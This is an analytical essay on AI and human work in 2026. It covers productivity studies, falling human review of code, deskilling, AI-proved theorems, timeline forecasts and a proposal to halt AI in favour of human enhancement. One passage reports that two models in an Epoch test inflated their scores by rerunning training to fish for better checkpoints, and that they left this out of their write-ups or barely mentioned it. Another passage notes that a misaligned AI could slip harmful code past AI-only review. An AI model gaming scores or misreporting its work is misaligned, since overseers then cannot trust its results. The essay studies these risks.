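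When a person and an AI are about equally good at a task, pooling their opinions works better than letting one overrule the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out.

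The benefit of combining people's judgments with an AI's depends on how far apart they are in accuracy. If two doctors and an AI are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the doctors still 80, the vote is right about 96 per cent of the time, which is worse for the patient than relying on the AI alone. A weighted vote could avoid this loss, but it would give the doctors a weight close to zero.

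### What programmers gain

Programming provides better evidence about current tools, since programmers took up AI early and keep detailed records of their work. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them list 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, which suggests that people's own impressions of these tools are weak evidence.

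METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, starting in August 2025. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, and the interval again included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which makes it hard to say how long any task took.

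*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output in June 2025, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). By April 2026 the average active developer averaged 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so the study compared each developer with their own earlier record and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. It attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

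The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts working on mature projects lost time.

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write without a matching increase in useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that suggest code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180 per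 cent. But in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that the number of software releases rose by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review, test and polish the code, and AI speeds up these steps much less. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are no use by themselves, and it is very high for two brands of petrol. If AI and human effort count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the standard formula is:

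output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* and *H* are the amounts of AI and human effort compared with the starting point, and the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling *A* alone raises it by 21 per cent. Even unlimited AI raises it by only 26 per cent, because the amount of human effort limits output.

While this pattern lasts, people are still essential and better AI brings only modest gains. The pattern also gives every company a strong reason to automate the human steps, because those steps limit output.

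Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people were still involved in most of the work at a leading laboratory in late 2026. Decrypt's October article, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This percentage does not measure how much each person contributed, since it would presumably count both a programmer who redesigns the change and one who tells the agent to try again.

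The measured gains from AI tools are in writing code, especially new code. AI developers probably depend on coding more than alignment researchers do, so these tools may well speed up AI development more than safety research.

### What people stopped checking

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

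The share of pull requests that received a human comment also fell, from 39 per cent in early 2025 to 21 per cent in April 2026. In both periods, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The number with human comments was about eight a month per developer in early 2025 and nine in April 2026, so people examined roughly the same amount of code as before. The number that no human reviewed rose from about two a month per developer to 14.

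The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. AI reviewers may be good enough for most changes. But developers mostly reverse changes when somebody notices a mistake quickly, so this measure can miss problems that appear years later in code nobody understands.

Code from people who run many AI agents is the least likely to be reviewed by someone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code for AI research and development from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, although this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. For pull requests from people operating fleets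 of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

This weakens the safety case for AI tools, which depends on people making the decisions. Someone who approves a change without reading it has only formally made a decision. A misaligned AI would have the best chance of inserting something harmful in changes that only another AI reviews.

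### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on AI may also become worse at judging its work. The clearest evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

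A randomised experiment suggests that AI can also make it harder to learn a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they hadn't used before, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group saved hardly any time on the tasks. Its members who asked the assistant for explanations, instead of only having it write the code, tended to learn more.

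The evidence from chess points the other way. Kasparov noted that cheap programs gave children a first-rate opponent at home, even in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15, and his record stood until 1991. Players then broke the record 20 times in less than two decades. The difference is probably that chess players train with engines but compete without them, so they have to remember what they learn, while a programmer or doctor who always has the AI available does not.

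Skill loss could shorten the time that people in a field remain useful alongside AI. In the formula for overruling an AI, a less skilled person has a lower *p* and a higher *q*, so she stops being useful at a lower level of AI accuracy. Her employer might then conclude that AI had become too good to need human help, when part of the reason was that people had stopped practising.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

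Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since then mathematicians have wanted to formalise it, which means rewriting it in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a community project to do this, which he expected to take years.

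In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set the company's Claude model to work on the problem. Dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng occasionally set their priorities, once asking them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. People "wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement" of the goal, according to Anthropic's technical account.

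Peng could safely direct so many agents alone because Lean checked their proof mechanically and another program confirmed that they had proved the right theorem. Reading the finished proof himself would have taken about 450 days, at one line a second for eight hours a day. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. An agent that designs a drug trial or writes a safety policy can produce pages faster than anyone can read them, and no program can certify that the result is sound.

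The agents relied on earlier human work, following a published simplification of Wiles's proof and building on Lean's existing library of mathematics. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his colleagues at Columbia University had built. It maps which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory whose members worked on the platform, credits it with making the proof possible. As with the amateurs in freestyle chess, the most useful human contribution was a better way to organise the machines.

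The work done in the 11 days comes close to standalone AI, if the test is whether it would still have been done without the person. Peng's instructions may have saved time, but nothing suggests that the agents would have failed without them. Prove2Me was essential, but people had to invent it only once. In a later experiment, agents running on three ordinary Claude subscriptions used it to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

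The achievement is limited evidence of what AI can do in research, because mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and how to prove it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. But in formalisation, human-AI teams seem to have been best for a few years at most, compared with two decades in chess.

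### Whether AI can stay a tool

Several writers argue that advanced AI need not displace people. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggests that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One might design a bridge, a second look for flaws in the design and a third estimate the cost, and each would stop when its task was done. Together the services could do whatever a superintelligence could, including developing better services, but none would need long-term aims of its own.

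Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants the law to keep AI a tool. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) warns against systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at its job, but it isn't general and doesn't act by itself, so people can control it. Aguirre proposes limits on computing power and strict legal liability for companies that combine all three properties.

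Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They think AI will spread gradually too, and that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also think businesses have little use for a system they can't control.

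Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would defeat any voluntary arrangement to use AI only as a tool. A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a person, while an agent AI acts for itself. Waiting for a person's approval takes time, so a company that stopped waiting would beat its competitors that didn't. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to look at, run their own experiments and decide how long to think about a problem.

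Events at the company in He and colleagues' study closely fit the argument about competition. Its technology chief asked for more merged pull requests, and within months AI was reviewing more of the code than people were. As far as the study shows, nobody set out to reduce human oversight. Gwern's other prediction also has some support. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because it can test its ideas on partial proofs as it goes. A tool that only answered questions couldn't test its ideas this way.

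Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects on output arrive slowly. Output at the company barely changed when the order came and took ten months to double, and across GitHub a large rise in coding has led to few extra releases and no extra downloads. But the comparison with electricity seems to understate how fast the work itself changes. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in little more than a year. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, which is unusually favourable, and other firms will take longer. Still, companies gain most by removing the human bottleneck that now delays AI's effects, so its existence today is weak evidence that people will remain in control.

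The Fermat project looks a lot like Drexler's services. Each agent had a limited task, agents checked one another's statements, and the work ended when the theorem was proved. None of this required an AI with ambitions of its own, which is encouraging for alignment. But the agents chose which theorem to attempt next, and humans did almost none of the thinking while the work was under way. A network of services is still standalone AI, though it might be safer than a single powerful agent.

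Gwern's argument is weakest against Aguirre's proposal, because a law that binds every company removes the advantage of going first. But it is hard to decide what the law should forbid. The Fermat proof used a general-purpose model about as capable as a product Anthropic already sold. The same model can check one lemma for a mathematician or run for 11 days with hardly any instructions, depending on the software around it and how often the user checks on it. A regulator who inspected only the model couldn't tell which of these uses it was meant for.

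## Standalone AI in 2026 and which route is ahead

By late 2026, AI could answer mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations, but it couldn't yet do an ordinary research job to the standard an employer expects. The length of that gap matters a great deal for augmentation because the biological methods need decades. In almost all current forecasts, standalone AI reaches transformative capability first.

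### Two famous problems in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

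*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a much simpler setting, and steered the work towards the right full-scale version of it. He says Claude then did much of the inventing and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on 6 October to 16 November.

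In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that AI couldn't have proved the hypothesis without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt supports him. When Anthropic staff asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, it failed, though it found a new result about the Riemann zeta function. If the test is whether the work would have got done without the person, the proof was the work of a human-AI team. But Alpöge says his main contribution was choosing the direction, and a later model might be able to do that too.

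Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and a stricter standard also forbids creases. The conjecture held that any four-dimensional shape that matches the sphere by the first standard also matches it by the second. The model found an "exotic" sphere that matches only by the first. OpenAI's six papers, dated 4 December, conclude that there are infinitely many such spheres, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

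One of the two proofs uses monopoles, a tool borrowed from physics, and has been checked in Lean. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined a few years earlier. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) invited people to use their own AIs to check that proof too. This result looks closer to standalone AI than the Riemann proof does, although people had built some of the main tools.

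Hardly anyone expected AI to get this far so soon. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time a language model had settled even a fairly famous problem. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035 just before the proof was announced. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

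It is much less clear what success in mathematics implies about other work. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Marcus points out that Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalised, and that medicine and business have nothing similar. Both think AI does best where it can check its own work, but they disagree about how many fields allow this, and above all about whether AI research does.

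### Work that is harder to check

In October, Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested this by giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

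On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training, and the figure drops to 15 per cent after accounting for that and excluding gains from outside the rules. Even this smaller improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved almost no improvement.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". As with selecting embryos, the best of ten runs will usually score well above the average, but if the runs differ only by chance, the method hasn't improved. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up and Fable mentioned them only in passing, so Epoch's researchers had to check everything by hand.

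Newer models had probably read about the human method in training but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after some discouraging experiments. This suggests that models have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

Training methods can be tested, so the result counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's claim. AI research probably differs from mathematics in the quality of the test. Lean rejects a false step no matter how often an agent retries it, while a training run is expensive and gives a noisy score that an agent can improve by luck. AI research may therefore be harder to automate than mathematics, though a single task is weak evidence, and both models in the main test had successors by the time Epoch published.

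Epoch also tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable improved by 17 points in about a month, while Astra did not improve.

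None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is the most serious fault for automation because a model can't improve its work by checking it if it can't tell good work from bad.

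### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI can make research faster without doing a researcher's whole job. On 22 November OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of five means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between five equally likely continuations.

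Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

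This could mean that AI is now helping to build better AI, but there is a more ordinary explanation. A commenter, gw (2026), notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model it finished around March 2026 brought together two years of research. The company may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it couldn't use before. In that case the decline should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is the cause, it should continue or get steeper. The next few models will help distinguish the two explanations.

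Perplexity also leaves a lot out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is more direct evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it to show that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress, and he now expects full automation of AI research sooner. Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends, he argues, on a loop with three steps:

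1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments gets in the way.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

This is a measurable form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Davidson thinks the evidence strengthens the first step a lot and the other two only a little. A doubling rules out the view that computing power limits research so tightly that extra labour is nearly useless, but that limit could still appear later. The doubling would also exceed the maximum in the previous section's formula for programmers, where even unlimited AI raised output by only 26 per cent. Either bottlenecks limit AI research less than they limit shipping software, or the doubling has some other cause.

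The blogger nostalgebraist, responding to METR's assessment, suggests another cause in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training later.

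If AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, each unit of research effort must be producing more than before. That partly defends Davidson's argument, because it strengthens the third step. But it helps the loop only if the higher return lasts, and a new training method may bring only a one-time gain.

In October, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the Decrypt article that also reported how many of DeepMind's code changes needed people. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping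 to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. AI might help a company release models more often without increasing the total progress it makes each year. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since the October figures. The October statement is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend and a company has little to gain from understating its own speed.

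### How long each route takes

The table compares how soon each method could produce a working researcher. For standalone AI, this means a system that can do a researcher's whole job, which is a reasonable stand-in for transformative capability. The last column adds up the three before it, counting from the start of 2027. Times are in years, and question marks indicate guesses.

| Route | Time between improvements | Research still needed | Time to deploy | Time until the result can do research | First results at work |
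|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection (a few IQ points) | 25 | 0 | under 1 | 25 | about 2052 |
| Embryos with many edits | 25 | 10–20? | 1 | 25 | 2063–2073? |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | 25 | 10–20? | 6–8 | 25 | 2068–2080? |
| Gene editing in adult brains | 5? | 15–30? | 1–2? | 0–1? | 2043–2060? |
| Implants that improve thinking | 5–10? | 15–30? | 5–10? | 0–1? | 2047–2068? |
| Whole-brain emulation | under 1? | 30 or more? | under 1? | under 1? | 2057 or later? |
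| AI tools | under 1 | 0 | under 1 | 0 | already |
| Standalone AI | under 1 | 1–13? | under 1 | 0 | 2028–2040? |

The most certain entries are the 25 years a child takes to grow up and the short times for AI. A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 will be 25 in about 2052. An AI company can deploy a new model within months, and gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. At two models a year, a company would release about fifty in those 25 years.

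The estimates of remaining research time are the weakest. The ten-year minimum for the laboratory methods loosely follows the Oregon team's view that trials of its egg technique were at least a decade away. It leaves out the years a cautious regulator might spend watching the first children grow up. The entries for adult brains and emulation have even less support, and gene editing in adults may never raise intelligence at all. The range for standalone AI comes from the forecasts described below.

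Even large errors in these estimates wouldn't put the embryo methods first. If scientists solved every problem with editing embryos on 1 January 2027, the first edited people still wouldn't turn 25 until about 2052. Prodigies who did important work at 18 would do it in about 2045. But almost all of the delay for adult methods is research, which a discovery could shorten. Cutting it from 15 years to 5 would bring adult gene editing forward to the early 2030s, ahead of the slower forecasts for AI.

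### Forecasts with dates

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

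The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away or more. The researcher Ege Erdil gave longer estimates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

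| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
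| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

These forecasts are about different things. A system could meet Legg's definition and fail Hassabis's test badly, since typical people can't derive general relativity either. Patel's forecast relies heavily on recent progress in mathematics, so it depends on the generalisation that Marcus doubts. Hassabis and Legg know much that outsiders don't, but they have also spent their careers working from the belief that AGI is achievable.

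Forecasters have expected AI progress both too early and too late. The Air Force study that Licklider cited was right that machines would do little important thinking before 1980, but Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that AI would arrive in 2020 was too early for anything like these definitions. Forecasters then underestimated progress in mathematics in 2026. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

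None of the four forecasts covers augmentation. Yudkowsky's 1999 list put both routes on one timetable, but its first prediction, that adults would be re-engineered to be more rational by 2015, did not come true. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought AI might plausibly be the first route to intelligence far beyond the human level, while biology could produce weaker forms. *New cause area* used an estimate of 40 to 50 years for enhancement, close to the table's range for edited embryos, even though its author wants enhancement to come sooner.

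### Which order is likeliest

The most likely outcome is that AI reaches transformative capability before intelligence augmentation does. This will happen if AI developers overcome the weaknesses that Epoch found, as long as they do so before the 2060s and nobody stops them. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or skill in mathematics to carry over quickly to everything else.

AI could then speed up biology. This is less likely than AI merely coming first, because the AI would also have to be good at experimental science, where tests are slower and noisier than a training run, and people would have to remain in charge and still want to be enhanced. AI would help some methods far more than others. If AI arrived in 2030 and finished the research on edited embryos in two years, the first edited adults would still not start work until about 2058. Emulation would gain the most, because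 AI researchers could shorten nearly all of its delay and no one would have to grow up afterwards. Implants and adult gene editing would gain too, though doctors would still need years to learn whether a treatment was safe over the long term. People enhanced in this way might help to oversee the very capable AI that already existed, but they would be too late to help decide how to build the first one.

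Augmentation would come first only if AI stalled or people stopped it. Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, allows a rough estimate of how likely a long enough delay is. If the chance of full automation is the same every year, that median implies about 5 per cent a year, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that nobody has achieved it by 2063, when the first heavily edited people could start work. If editing has an even chance of working by then, augmentation has a 7 or 8 per cent chance of coming first. On the other three forecasters' dates, the chance would be far smaller. It could also be somewhat higher, because several decades of failure would suggest that the problem was harder than anyone had thought, and the yearly chance of automation would fall.

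A stall in AI progress would have to last much longer than any so far. The two AI "winters", when disappointment led to funding cuts, began in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and each ended within about a decade. Another of that length would move Erdil's median to about 2050, still before the earliest date for edited embryos. For the adult methods, a shorter delay would be enough, perhaps until the 2040s, but they are the least likely to work. A deliberate halt could last as long as governments were willing to enforce it, but they would have to enforce it for more than 35 years for edited embryos to come first.

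## The proposal to halt AI and enhance people

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to impose a halt of that kind. Under their plan, every country would stop developing more capable AI. Biologists would use the time to produce researchers somewhat smarter than anyone who has ever lived. These researchers would then spend years or decades working out how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one.

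Yudkowsky called for the halt in the 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted to end all large training runs and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. In interviews that year, he described human enhancement as one of several long shots and doubted there would be time for genetic engineering. He later gave a whole interview on enhancement, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. He and Soares call enhancement the most promising use of a halt that they know of in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They think it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and they want people to explore other ideas too.

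Neither of them wants to rule out superintelligence forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

The plan depends on four premises:

1. Today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that only looks right.
2. People somewhat cleverer than the best living minds could.
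3. Enhanced people would keep human motives, which makes them much safer to create than a superintelligent AI.
4. Enhancement would come too late if AI development continued alongside it.

According to the proposal, someone who rejects enhancement can still support the halt, because the halt is meant to prevent the immediate danger however people use the time it provides.

### Telling a real solution from an apparent one

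Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is unsolvable, but they argue that if researchers today believe they have solved it, that is poor evidence that they have. They compare the field to alchemy. Lead can be turned into gold, and physicists can do it by knocking particles off lead atoms. Knowing how to do this should feel different from only thinking you know, but it didn't feel different to the alchemists. Most scientists can recover from this kind of mistake, but the builders of the first superintelligence might not get a second try.

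Disagreement among alignment researchers gives the premise some support. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or his fellow researcher Paul Christiano. Both men are honest and well informed, yet at least one must be badly wrong about his own subject, and their colleagues couldn't agree which. Carlsmith adds that the field is young, so more research might settle many of these disputes.

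An example shows why mistaken confidence matters so much. Suppose researchers consider 20 proposals, of which one would work. They accept a sound proposal 90 per cent of the time and each unsound one with probability *f*. On average they accept 0.9 sound proposals and 19*f* unsound ones, so the chance that an accepted proposal works is 0.9/(0.9 + 19*f*).

| Chance of accepting an unsound proposal (*f*) | Chance that an accepted proposal works |
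|---|---|
| 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Recognising sound proposals more often would barely help. If the researchers accepted every sound proposal but still accepted a fifth of the unsound ones, only 21 per cent of the accepted proposals would work. They need to get better at rejecting unsound proposals, which is the ability Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhancement would provide.

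### Whether cleverer people would know better

The authors have in mind people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann. They think such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it wouldn't. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another supplement, gives the everyday example of people who would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and under budget unless it was going to.

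Einstein is their example of someone who didn't need trial and error. He worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. But his path to the theory is also evidence against them, because perhaps the best theorist alive was confident in a mistake that an observation helped to correct. In 1913 he published equations for gravity that were wrong. He defended them for two years, partly with an argument that equations of the kind he later adopted couldn't work. He dropped them in the autumn of 1915, partly because they gave the wrong orbit for Mercury.

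Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people who are better than Einstein. But nobody has ever met such a person, so there is no evidence that the fault disappears just above his level. The research on IQ and rationality that Muehlhauser cited in 2013 suggests it might not.

This claim is partly testable, unlike most claims about superintelligence. Enhanced researchers could predict how long their projects would take, which experiments would succeed and which of a hundred difficult proofs contained an error, and other people could check the predictions. If the researchers were right 99 per cent of the time when they claimed 99 per cent certainty, there would be reason to trust them more on alignment. The test would still be incomplete, because people can be well calibrated about subjects where they get regular feedback and overconfident about a subject where they have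 had none.

Under the proposal, the enhanced researchers would design a machine whose aims make control unnecessary. The plan therefore doesn't require them to control a vastly superhuman machine, which someone with an IQ of 200 might be no more able to do than a child could control an adult. The researchers would also build the machine rather than "grow" it, the proposal's term for today's method of training a system without understanding what results.

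### How long the halt would have to last

The authors expect the halt to last several decades, but they don't think it could last forever. Researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or somebody would evade the ban.

The length of the halt depends on the method of enhancement. The table takes the waits estimated in the previous section and adds 10 to 30 years for the alignment work, which is one reading of the proposal's "years or decades".

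| Method | Years until the first enhanced researchers start work | Total length of the halt in years |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos with many edits | 36–46 | 46–76 |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | 41–53 | 51–83 |
| Implants that improve thinking | 20–41 | 30–71 |
| Gene editing in adult brains | 16–33 | 26–63 |

Ordinary embryo selection isn't in the table because a few extra IQ points wouldn't make anyone smarter than Einstein. Emulation would still need 30 years or more of research, but the alignment work could then go quickly, because emulated researchers running 100 times faster than biological ones would do 30 years of thinking in under four months.

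Even these totals may be too low for the genetic methods. The proposal calls for a large number of enhanced researchers, but the children would choose their own careers. If clinics produced 1,000 edited children a year and one in twenty chose to work on alignment, assembling a team of 500 would take ten years after the first of them grew up.

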